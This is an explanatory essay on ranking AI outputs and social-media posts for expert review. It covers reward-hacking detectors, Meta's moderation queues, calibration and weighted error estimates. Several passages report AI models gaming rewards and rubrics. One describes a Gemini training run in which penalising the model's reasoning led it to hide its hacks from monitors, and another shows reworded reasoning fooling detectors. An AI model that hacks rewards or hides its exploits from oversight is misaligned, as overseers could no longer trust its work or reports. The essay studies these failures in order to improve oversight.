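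The small detector is also easy to fool. When Belenky and colleagues had a language model reword the reasoning in 30 hacked transcripts in neutral technical terms, the detector missed seven. In a short artificial text, changing one token raised the detector's estimated chance of a hack from 0.3% to 88%. A policy trained against such a detector might learn to evade it.

On MALT, METR found that access to the agent's reasoning made little difference when monitors looked for reward hacking. It suspects this is because a hack usually shows up in the agent's code. Its best monitors caught 80 to 90% of problem runs at a false alarm rate of 5%. The results for *Terminal Wrench* may differ because some of its exploits closely resemble legitimate work, and rewording the reasoning reduced detection most for those exploits.

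A model's reasoning may also be a poor guide early in training, when patching an exploit would help most. The research group EleutherAI gradually trained a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits contained no such words, and many looked accidental. At a later checkpoint, 32 of 192 contained no such words. The model learned from examples instead of from reward, so the timing could differ in an ordinary training run.

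### Hacks with ordinary scores and convincing hacks

Many overrated outputs never reach the top of the ranking. In the bell-curve model, about 2.3% of outputs have an error above 2. An expert who read the top 1% by reward would find only about a fifth of them, because the rest are of lower quality and their rewards fall below the cutoff. That is still about 19 times as many as a random 1% would contain. However, a poor answer with an average reward will almost never reach an expert this way.

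Reviewers who read only high-reward outputs would also see few failed hacks. An agent that tries to edit a test file and makes a mistake may earn no reward, but the attempt still shows that the policy is looking for exploits. *HackTrace* (2026) presents a detector that reads a model's internal activations while the model writes code. Based on 173,561 transcripts, the paper concludes that such detectors should be trained on all attempted hacks, not only successful ones. The training labels should therefore include some low-scoring runs.

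Ranking by reward also fails when honest and dishonest solutions both earn the maximum reward. Many coding environments give a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. In the cleaned version of *Terminal Wrench* that Belenky and colleagues used, 5,902 runs earned the reward, of which 2,386 were hacks and 3,516 were honest. Choosing among the successful runs requires other clues, such as how few steps an agent took or whether it also fails easier tasks.

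Expert reviews can contain the same mistakes as the reward, especially if the experts use the same criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90% of the weight in the rubrics it studied went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something. After training, answers met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but met 49.6% of the criteria about what to avoid, down slightly from 51.6%. Answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims.

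*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Trained policies covered more of the required points, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. A physician who checks a high-scoring answer against the training rubric might therefore approve it. Physicians seem more likely to find this kind of error if they judge whether the answer would be safe and useful for the patient before they see the rubric or the score.

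Reviewers also need evidence that wasn't used to calculate the reward. Someone who watched the tomato task through the same sensor as the agent would see tomatoes that looked watered. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model on 40 agent transcripts, giving it the task description and the result but no record of how the reward was calculated. The model missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The test was small and involved no human experts, but experts given the same material would also lack that record. For the faulty code in the invented pool, an expert should see the test files and the results on new inputs, because a list of passed tests would make the code look correct.

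## Expected stakes and the review queues of content platforms

A high reward doesn't show how much harm an output could do. In the invented pool, the faulty code (D) has the highest reward, but a mistake in the payment instruction (F) would cost twenty times as much as a mistake in D. An organisation that reviews outputs to prevent harm can instead rank them by how much loss each minute of expert time would prevent:

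priority = P(bad) × loss if the output stands × P(review prevents the loss) / review time

The product of the first two factors is the *expected loss*. The table calculates it from the average of the four models' probabilities.

| Output | Chance it is bad | Cost if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Routine correct answer | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| B. Joke on which people differ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 |
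| C. Answer to an unfamiliar drug question | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| D. Faulty code that special-cases its tests | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| E. Answer in a rare format | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 |
| F. Payment instruction | 0.10 | 200 | 20 |

By expected loss alone, F comes first and C second. The time review takes and the share of the loss it prevents can reverse this order. Suppose F takes ten minutes to check and the payment has usually gone through by then, so review prevents only 10% of the loss. C takes five minutes, and the answer waits for approval, so review prevents 90%. The priority is then 0.2 for F and 1.8 for C. Park and colleagues' results also give some support for considering factors besides risk.

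D comes fifth because the models give it only a 2% chance of being bad. With the correct probability of 1, its expected loss would be 10 and it would tie with C. A higher cost estimate would hardly help, since it would have to rise from 10 to 500 for D to tie with C.

Calibration also matters more when outputs are ranked by expected loss than when they are ranked by confidence alone. Suppose one output has a 2% chance of being bad, with a loss of 100 if it is, and another has a 10% chance, with a loss of 30. The expected losses are 2 and 3. A model that estimates the chances at 5% and 12% still correctly ranks the second output as more likely to be bad, but the expected losses become 5 and 3.6, so the first output is wrongly ranked above the second.

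### Ranking posts on Facebook

Social media platforms have for years ranked posts for human review by expected harm. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a good deal about how it does this. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) reports that in late 2021 about 15,000 reviewers checked more than two million posts a day, or roughly 130 each. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 60 billion Facebook posts a month for 2023. At those rates, human reviewers check about one post in a thousand.

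Reviewers originally worked through the posts that users had reported, in chronological order. King and Gotimer (2020), in *How We Review Content*, described a new system that ranks posts by three signals:

- *virality*, or how quickly a post is spreading
- the severity of the possible harm
- the likelihood that the post breaks the rules

The system may remove a post automatically if it rates a violation as nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for people to review. King and Gotimer, both directors at Meta, acknowledged that reviewers would be less likely to see reports of mild violations that few people were viewing. Meta later said that when it relied on reports, reviewers had often spent too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts, and many of their decisions did little to improve its classifiers.

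Likelihood corresponds to the first factor in the priority formula, and severity and virality together correspond to the loss. The three signals leave out review time, which Facebook's own researchers include in *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021). They define a post's *review value* as the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort it takes. Accounting for effort can make a large difference, because a decision takes anywhere from a few seconds to many minutes. If a comment and a video have the same expected harm, but the comment takes ten seconds to review and the video ten minutes, the comment has 60 times the review value.

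### How a queue works

Makhijani and colleagues describe a system with several levels:

1. A user reports a post or a classifier flags it, which creates a *job*. Two reports can create two jobs for the same post, and a report about a whole page can produce separate jobs for its posts.
2. The job joins a queue of similar jobs, such as suspected hate speech from one region.
3. When a reviewer becomes free, the system chooses a group of queues, then a queue that matches the reviewer's skills, then the job with the highest priority in that queue.
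4. The reviewer leaves the post up, takes action against it or passes the job to someone else.

Reviewers differ in the languages they read and the violations they know well, so the most urgent job may have to wait for the right person. Priorities also change during the wait, because a post's expected views depend on how quickly it is spreading. The system can reorder the jobs as new forecasts arrive.

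One formula that Makhijani and colleagues tested gives extra weight to chosen topics:

score = predicted views × max(1, w₁p₁, w₂p₂, w₃p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the estimated chances that a post is about civic affairs, health or COVID-19, and the weights w set how much each topic matters. A post with 10,000 predicted views, a 50% chance of being about health and a health weight of 4 scores 20,000. It therefore ranks above an ordinary post with 15,000 predicted views. In the simulation, a weight of about 4 on all three topics gave at least half the possible gain in coverage of those topics, and reviewers covered only modestly fewer widely viewed posts overall.

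Strict ranking can leave a queue with no reviewers if everyone who could work on it can also work on something more important. A platform can avoid this by giving each queue a share of reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues simulated three groups of queues, A, B and C, with most of the valuable jobs in A and C. When reviewers were scarce, working through the groups in the order A, B, C prevented more harm, because reviewers spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, giving 40% of requests to B and the rest to A and C together prevented more harm, because reviewers reached C sooner.

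Their most useful result for a small team of experts is probably that waits can grow sharply when reviewers are almost fully occupied. In one example, moving a queue to a different review centre raised the share of reviewers' available time spent on jobs from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average wait for a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. A ranking that sends experts slightly more than they can handle may therefore delay every decision, including the urgent ones.

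### Putting classifiers on one scale

Meta has separate classifiers for hate speech, nudity, terrorism and other violations, and simple rules that look for particular phrases. A score of 0.8 from one classifier may mean something quite different from 0.8 from another. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021), which studies the same problem, notes that the scores need calibration before a platform can compare them.

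Meta first avoided comparing different types of violation by giving each type a fixed share of its reviewers. That worked badly when trends changed, so the company moved to a single model that scored posts for every type of violation. The single model was better overall but less precise on particular violations than the specialised classifiers.

Avadhanula and colleagues went back to the specialised classifiers and learned how to rescale them. Their system sorts each classifier's scores into bins and multiplies the scores in each bin by a factor β, which it estimates from posts that people have already reviewed:

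β = Σ xy / Σ x²

Here x is the classifier's score for a post and y is the reviewer's severity rating, with 0 for a harmless post. Suppose a hate speech classifier gave two posts a score of 0.8, and reviewers rated their severity at 4 and 0. Then β is 3.2 / 1.28 = 2.5, and the next post with a score of 0.8 has a predicted severity of 2. If a nudity classifier also gave two posts a score of 0.8, but reviewers rated their severity at 0.8 and 0, β would be 0.5 and the predicted severity would be 0.4. When several classifiers score the same post, the system uses the highest predicted severity.

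The system learns a post's true severity only if someone reviews it. If a classifier starts with a low β, few of its posts reach reviewers, and the system may never find out that the classifier has improved. Researchers call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machine, because a gambler learns only about the machines he plays. The standard remedy is to add a bonus for lack of evidence. In this system the bonus to β is

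u = σ √(log(1/δ) / Σ x²)

where σ measures how much severity varies around the prediction and δ is the accepted chance that the true β is higher still. With σ = 2 and δ = 0.05, a classifier with four reviewed posts at a score of 0.8 gets a bonus of 1.73 in predicted severity. After 100 such reviews, the bonus falls to 0.35. Some reviews therefore go to posts that don't look especially harmful but would show how reliable a classifier is.

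The bonus also lets Meta add new classifiers quickly. After the 2021 European football championship final, people used certain emojis to abuse Black players. The emojis were harmless in other contexts, and retraining the existing classifiers would have taken time, so staff wrote a simple detector for posts that combined them with football. The system could then use reviews to estimate how useful the detector was, and reduce the detector's weight once the trend passed. It updates its estimates every five minutes and gives less weight to older posts.

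Predicted severity then goes into a measure called *integrity value*:

integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Reviewers first see the posts whose integrity value is changing fastest. For example, if two posts are equally severe, and one will gain 10,000 views over the next month while the other will gain 6,000 in the next hour, the second is more urgent because it would gain far more views during an hour's delay.

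Meta tested the method against its single-model ranking over twelve days in August 2021, with more than two million reviews. For the same reviewer time, integrity value rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the single-model ranking would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match the new method, which is the work of about 390 full-time reviewers at 2,000 hours each.

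This is one of the few measurements of a stakes ranking in real use, but the interval includes gains close to zero. The measure also depends on Meta's own view forecasts and severity scale, so it shows that the method served the company's priorities more efficiently, but not that those priorities were right. Both groups in the test ranked posts by stakes, and neither used random or chronological order. Meta dropped the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets midway because of world events, so the result provides little evidence of how the ranking performs in a crisis.

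### When a review would change the decision

Platforms often use two thresholds for a post's average expected harm. They remove posts above the higher threshold, keep posts below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviews, because a reviewer wouldn't necessarily change the platform's decision on a post with a borderline average.

Suppose each post has a score. A positive score is the harm done by leaving up a harmful post, and the size of a negative score is the harm done by removing a harmless one. In one type of post, every post scores 0.1, so the platform can remove them all without review and do no harm. In another type, 10% of posts score 8 and 90% score −2. The average is −1, so the platform keeps them without review. This does an average harm of 0.8 per post (10% of 8), while removing them would do 1.8. Reviewing the second type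 therefore prevents an average harm of 0.8 per post, while reviewing the first prevents none. A rule that sends posts for review when their average score is near 0 would pick the first type.

The BACID algorithm multiplies this avoidable loss by how long a post would stay visible. It sends the post to reviewers only if a weighted version of the result exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. As the queue grows, a post therefore needs higher stakes to get in. In the paper's simulations, BACID clearly beat rules that ignore queue length.

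Lykouris and Weng also separate the value of a review for the post itself from its value for later decisions. When their system has little evidence on whether to keep or remove a type of post, it sends one to a queue that reviewers serve first, even if that post's own stakes would not justify a review. This queue holds at most one post at a time, so reviews done for learning cannot use up the capacity for preventing harm. An organisation that reviews model outputs could use the same arrangement, but the mathematical guarantees assume that reviewers always judge correctly, and real experts make mistakes.

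### Volumes and mistakes since 2025

In January 2025 Meta narrowed what its systems look for. They still search for illegal content and severe violations, but Meta now relies more on users' reports to find milder ones, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). For milder violations, this is a partial return to the report-driven review that the 2020 system replaced.

Meta reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by half, while *prevalence*, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break the rules, barely changed for most violations. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in violent and graphic content to the changes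 made to reduce mistakes. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, objected that the figures probably don't reflect what is happening on Meta's platforms, because Meta had changed some of its rules at the same time, including how it assesses hate speech. That seems fair, because a post that no longer breaks a rule no longer counts towards prevalence.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for mistaken removals. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced that quarter, and about one removal in ten was wrong. *Enforcement precision*, the share of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement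 Report* (2026) put average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026.

Changes in prevalence are harder to interpret. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 and had risen to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to adjustments in its detection systems and the rise to world events. Some other increases in 2025 occurred largely because new training changed how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimates. In 2026 Meta also began using AI to help measure prevalence. Both prevalence and precision combine the effects of automatic removal and human review, so neither can show how well the queue orders posts.

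Meta's queue for human review is shrinking. In March 2026 the company announced a gradual move to enforcement led by language models, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that it would cut back on outside moderators. By mid-2026 the models had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aims to replace 90% of requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. In its internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the change was too fast and that the company had too few measures of performance, which Meta disputes.

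People still make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives final appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police as examples. This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but it leaves fewer human reviews of ordinary posts, which a system like the one Avadhanula and colleagues built needs for calibration.

### Cross-check and the cost of waiting

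Wrongly removing a post can also do harm, for example when a platform deletes a journalist's report from a war. In 2013 Meta created a system, now called *cross-check*, that gives some posts an extra human review before the company acts against them. Its lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included politicians, human rights defenders, publishers and valuable advertisers.

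Meta has since added a second route, which ranks posts from any user by the risk of a mistaken removal. The ranking depends on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the removal is to be wrong, how many people the post would reach and who posted it. This is again an expected-stakes score, but for mistaken removals rather than missed violations.

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined the programme in 2022. Meta told the Board that it made about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* accepted that a system for preventing mistakes was reasonable at this scale, but found serious faults in this one:

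- Meta selected many of the protected users for business reasons, and journalists and civil society groups had less clear ways to join.
- Decisions on posts from listed users took more than five days on average. The posts stayed up in the meantime, when they were likely to be spreading fastest.
- The programme selected more posts than its reviewers could handle, which created a backlog.
- Meta did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

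Meta told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrong removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship".

A large expected audience makes it worse to leave up a post that breaks the rules, and also worse to remove one that doesn't. Audience size is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly, but whether to leave it up during the review depends on how likely and how severe the violation is. The Board's recommendation that Meta hide severe violations while reviewers decide follows this logic.

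Of the Oversight Board's 32 recommendations, Meta accepted 11 fully and 15 in part, declined five and continued to assess one, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021, later updated). Meta agreed to separate business interests from human rights where possible. It declined to let users apply for protection because it expected people to abuse the process.

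### Small languages and small audiences

A stakes ranking can only include harm that the platform can estimate. Until recently, Meta's systems covered about 80 languages. If no classifier works in a language, the platform has no likelihood estimate for posts in that language and depends on someone to report them. Posts in languages with few speakers also tend to have smaller audiences, which lowers their rank further.

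Finding a reviewer is the next difficulty. In its reply to the Board, Meta called review in the original language critical to accuracy, but said that it sometimes has no reviewers for a language and must use translation tools. The new AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, which should help posts get into the queue, but the scores may not be equally accurate in every language.

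Predicted views are also a poor measure of harm when the audience is tiny. For instance, an adult's message soliciting a child may have only one reader. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported more than 486,000 cases of inappropriate interactions with children to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The constant in the integrity value formula is meant for severe violations that few people will see. Suppose one post has one expected view and a severity of 100, and another has 50,000 expected views and a severity of 1. Without the constant, their scores are 100 and 50,000, so the mild post is reviewed first. With a constant of 1,000, the scores are 100,100 and 51,000, so the severe post is reviewed first. Someone has to choose the constant, and data on views can't determine how many mild harms equal one severe harm.

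### Trusted flaggers

In the European Union, platforms can't order their review queues entirely by their own formula, because Article 22 of the Digital Services Act requires them to give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that a national regulator has recognised for their expertise in identifying illegal content. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that the duty applies only within a flagger's area of expertise. More than 70 organisations, including the Bank of Ireland and Child Focus, had this status by mid-2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*.

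Platforms have run similar schemes voluntarily. A study for the European Commission found 47 such schemes, and platforms administered 31 of them. YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme accept organisations with expertise in any policy area, and Snapchat runs its own Trusted Flagger Program. The schemes often chose members by reputation.

An expert notice is good evidence that a post is illegal, so an ordinary stakes ranking would usually move it up anyway. But the legal duty applies even if few people will see the post or the harm is mild. It may also help with violations that no classifier detects, since the notice doesn't depend on the platform's scores. However, a careless flagger could take time away from more serious cases. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) states that platforms still have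 to verify that the content is illegal. The draft guidelines also provide for annual reports and for suspending or withdrawing trusted flagger status.

A company that reviews model outputs could adopt the idea without a law. For example, it could send a hospital pharmacist's complaint about an answer on a drug straight to an expert, and check from time to time how often each source's complaints are right.

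### From posts to model outputs

Many of these methods also apply to AI systems. Outputs can go to separate queues for medicine, law and code, with limits on how many wait in each. Companies that use several *guard models*, which are classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harmful content, also need to make their scores comparable. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested several corrections. For prompts, measuring a model's bias on a blank input and correcting for it worked best for most guard models. For answers, rescaling the model's confidence by a single number fitted on labelled examples generally worked better. A company may therefore need different corrections for prompts and answers.

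The loss is much harder to estimate. A platform can count a post's views and forecast how many more it will get. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, and the company rarely learns how that person used it. The nearest equivalent to views is how often the policy gives the same answer. If 50,000 people a day receive a slightly wrong answer, with a loss of 1 each, the total far exceeds the 200 at stake in the payment instruction. Developers could estimate this frequency by grouping answers by meaning and counting each group, but the count doesn't measure how much each reader relied on the answer.

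Experts reviewing model outputs also provide less information about severity than content moderators do. A moderator can usually judge a post against a written policy, but an expert may see that an answer about a drug is wrong without knowing whether the user takes another medicine that makes the mistake dangerous. With agents, the harm can appear long after the action and in a different place. If an agent deletes a file, the harm depends on who needed it and whether a backup exists. Without reliable severity labels, a company cannot fit factors like β and must rely on rougher signs, such as the amount of money involved, the agent's permissions, and whether anyone can undo the action.

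Content platforms also have more time for review than chatbots do. A post stays online, so a review an hour later can still prevent most of its views. A chatbot's answer reaches its reader within seconds, and a later review helps that reader only if the company can send a correction. Review therefore has almost no chance of preventing the loss unless the system holds the output until an expert has read it. Holding every answer would make a chatbot useless, and the backlog in cross-check shows how slow review can become even for selected cases. Holding outputs is more practical for an agent's rare and irreversible actions. If the payment in the invented pool waits for approval, and review then prevents 95% of the loss instead of 10%, its priority rises from 0.2 to 1.9, slightly above the drug question's 1.8.

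## What score-based selection leaves unseen

Combining several selection rules catches some outputs that a single rule would miss, but experts still won't read an output that ranks low under all of them. This can happen when judges make the same errors, or when a policy gives the same wrong answer every time. Because no expert labels the output, its scores aren't corrected, and similar outputs will probably rank low again the next day.

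### The cost of finding unflagged errors

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs in a day, of which 100 are bad. Experts read the 450 with the highest scores and find 70 of the bad ones. The other 30 are among the 9,550 that nobody reads, even though the score is very good. About 16% of the outputs it selects are bad, compared with 0.3% of the rest.

The fewer errors a score misses, the longer experts take to find one it missed. They read six or seven top-scored outputs for each bad one they find. Among the remaining outputs, they would have to read about 320 to find one, which would take about 27 hours at five minutes each.

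Fifty random checks of the rest have only about a 15% chance of including even one of the 30 bad outputs:

1 − (1 − 30/9,550)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.15

Raising the chance to 95% takes about 900 checks, or 75 hours, twice as long as the experts spent on the top 450. Finding no bad outputs in fifty random checks is also weak evidence that the rest are fine. Even if 550 of the 9,550 outputs were bad, fifty random checks would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

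Experts' mistakes matter more when bad outputs are this rare. If experts wrongly reject 1% of good outputs, 900 checks will produce about nine false rejections and three correct ones. Getting a second opinion on each rejection takes little extra work and removes most of the false ones.

If the same failure continues at the same rate, fifty random checks a day have a 95% chance of finding an example within about 19 days. That may be soon enough for a mild flaw in a chatbot's answers, but not for a failure in an agent that makes payments.

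### Error rates from an unfair sample

If the experts in this example read the top 450 outputs and 50 random ones from the rest, they will reject about 70 of the 500, or 14%, although the true error rate is 1%. Selection can also hide errors. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that checking mostly low-confidence answers leaves too few confident errors in the sample. They link this to *verification bias*, which occurs in medicine when doctors confirm a diagnosis for only some of the patients who took a test.

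The remedy is to count each reviewed output in proportion to how unlikely it was to be selected. For a pool of N outputs,

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ 1/(probability of selection)

where the sum runs over the outputs that experts rejected. The 450 top-scored outputs were certain to be read, so each counts once. Each of the others had a 50 in 9,550 chance, so a bad one among the fifty counts as 191 bad outputs.

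If all fifty are good, the estimate is 70/10,000, or 0.7%. If one is bad, the estimate rises to 261/10,000, or 2.6%. Over many repetitions the estimates average exactly 1%, but a single estimate is typically off by about 0.75 percentage points. An estimate from five hundred random checks would typically be off by only 0.43 points, but those checks would find about five bad outputs instead of 70.

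The weights work only if every output has some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for an output that can never appear in the sample. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimate leaves out exactly what such outputs contribute to the average loss. If experts read only the top 450 outputs, the formula gives 0.7% however many of the others are bad. The labels alone would be compatible with any error rate from 0.7% to 96.2%.

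Even badly calibrated confidence scores can still help measure a model's error rate. Choi and colleagues divide answers into bands by stated confidence, check a random sample from each band, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. They tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, using the known correct answers to simulate 5,000 audits for each number of answers checked and each way of dividing the checks among the bands. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%.

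With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every confidence band received the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when each band's share of the checks matched its share of the answers. By the standard formula, 200 random checks without bands would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional quotas helped a little, but equal quotas were considerably worse than ignoring confidence. Equal quotas did badly because most answers were in a few bands, and those bands received too few of the labels.

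A judge could check far more outputs than people can, but its own error rates then have to be known. If a judge accepts a share s of the good outputs, a share α of the bad ones, and a share q of all outputs, then

true share of good outputs = (q − α) / (s − α)

Suppose a judge accepts 84% of all outputs, 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. The true share of good outputs is then (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or 80%. But experts have to label a sample to estimate the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, and errors in those estimates change the result more when the two rates are close together.

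Choi and colleagues calculated how many expert labels this would take for 56 pairings of a model with a judge. It would take fewer labels than direct random checks in only six pairings, even if running the judge were free. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many expert labels. On a test with images, none of the 56 pairings saved labels. These figures come from multiple-choice questions, so the results could differ for long answers that take an expert half an hour to check.

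### When correcting the training data helps

One in seven of the 500 reviewed outputs is bad, compared with only one in a hundred in the pool. A flexible model trained on the reviewed outputs can still learn that bad outputs are common in one region and rare elsewhere. A simple model may be unable to fit both regions, and it will then fit the over-selected outputs better than the rest.

Farquhar and colleagues developed weights for training as well as for measurement. The calculation has to allow for items leaving the pool once they have a label. For the m-th of M items chosen from a pool of N, the better of their two versions gives the weight

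v = 1 + ((N − M) / (N − m)) × (1 / ((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the item's chance of being the m-th pick. With random selection every weight is 1. For the first of 500 picks from 10,000 outputs, an item with ten times the average chance gets a weight of 0.14, and one with half the average chance gets 1.95.

The weights clearly helped in linear regression. Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to nonlinear data, choosing which points to label with a rule that favoured unusual ones. These points pulled the unweighted line away from the fit they would have got by labelling the whole pool, and adding the weights brought it close to that fit.

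They then trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to recognise digits and items of clothing. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, but networks trained with them did no better than networks trained without them, and often did slightly worse.

Their explanation is that two biases partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new examples. A rule that picks hard examples pushes the training loss above the loss on the whole pool. Removing only the second bias leaves nothing to offset the first. The linear regression hardly overfitted, so removing the selection bias improved the results.

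A reward model that adjusts billions of parameters on a few thousand comparisons is more like those networks than like a straight line, so weighting its training data seems unlikely to help much. The case is less clear for a single linear layer on a frozen language model, which is linear but can have thousands of parameters. Farquhar and colleagues tested neither kind of model. They do recommend weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting no longer matters, and expect the weights to have more effect on very unbalanced data.

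### Penalties on flagged outputs

Developers often use flags to train the policy as well as to choose what experts read. When training penalises flagged outputs, the policy can avoid the penalty by producing fewer faults, or by producing faults that no longer trigger the flag. If nothing else detects the faults, both changes earn the same reward.

In October 2026, Google reported an example from a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon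 Safety & Security Report* (2026).

If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 1,000 hacks at the start of training there were about 1,260 by the end. The number of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 460. A team that tracked only the hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking was declining.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report on a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The evidence is limited because the first run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it only afterwards. But OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, and Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its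 reasoning.

Penalising only the faults that an expert confirms is better than penalising every flagged output, because good outputs then escape the penalty. However, the policy still gains by producing faults that the score misses. In the example with 10,000 outputs, suppose the policy loses 10 points of reward for each confirmed fault. It always loses 10 points for a flagged fault, but loses only 0.05 on average for an unflagged one, which has a 1 in 191 chance of being read.

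In principle, inverse-probability weights would equalise the expected penalties for flagged and unflagged faults. A fault found by a random check would receive a penalty of 1,910 points, which averages 10 points across all unflagged faults, including those the checks miss. But a rare penalty of that size could easily make training unstable, and it would greatly magnify the effect of any mistake by an expert. Repairing the test or environment that rewards the fault is usually more practical.

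Developers can also keep some detectors and expert labels out of training and use them only to check progress. If the number of flagged outputs and the error rate in a random sample both fall by half, the policy has probably improved. If the number of flagged outputs falls but the error rate stays the same, the flag has probably become less useful. The random sample has to be large enough to show the difference, and fifty outputs are far too few at an error rate of 1%.

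### Mixing random and scored selection

The simplest mixed design reserves a fixed share of the reviews for randomly selected outputs. This loses fewer errors than you might expect, because the random checks replace the lowest-ranked outputs that experts would otherwise have read. If the bottom 50 of the top 450 outputs include only two bad ones, giving those 50 reviews to random selection loses about two of the 70 errors.

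It is usually better to draw the random share from the outputs that no score has selected, rather than from the whole pool, and to use weights to calculate the overall error rate. Fifty random checks of the whole pool would give an estimate with a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for the weighted estimate above.

An organisation can also give each score its own quota. In the invented pool of six outputs, reserving one place each for the highest ensemble variance, reward and expected loss would send experts the drug question (C), the faulty code (D) and the payment instruction (F). Adding the three scores would require putting them on one scale first, and a very low value on one could cancel a high value on another. Quotas avoid both problems, but the organisation still has to decide how large each quota should be.

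**Selecting by probability.** A system can select outputs at random, with higher-scored outputs more likely to be picked. Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to convert any selection rule into a random one. One picks any output at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the top-ranked output. With ε = 0.1 and a budget of 500 reviews, about 50 outputs are picked at random. The other, *softmax*, makes each output's chance proportional to exp(score / T), where a larger T makes the chances more even. With T = 0.5, three outputs with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9% of being picked first.

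The image-sharing platform Pinterest has used a design of this kind every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. Each post gets the weight

w = views × (risk score^γ + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that gives every viewed post some chance of selection, and γ controls how strongly the sampling favours risky posts. To draw the sample, the system picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −log(U)/w, and takes the posts with the smallest results. A language model labels the selected posts, people check some of its labels, and the estimate weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

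Pinterest sets γ to 1. With the same number of labels, its samples in three policy areas contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. This is strong evidence that sampling with a score can yield many more violations while still allowing a fair estimate of how common they are.

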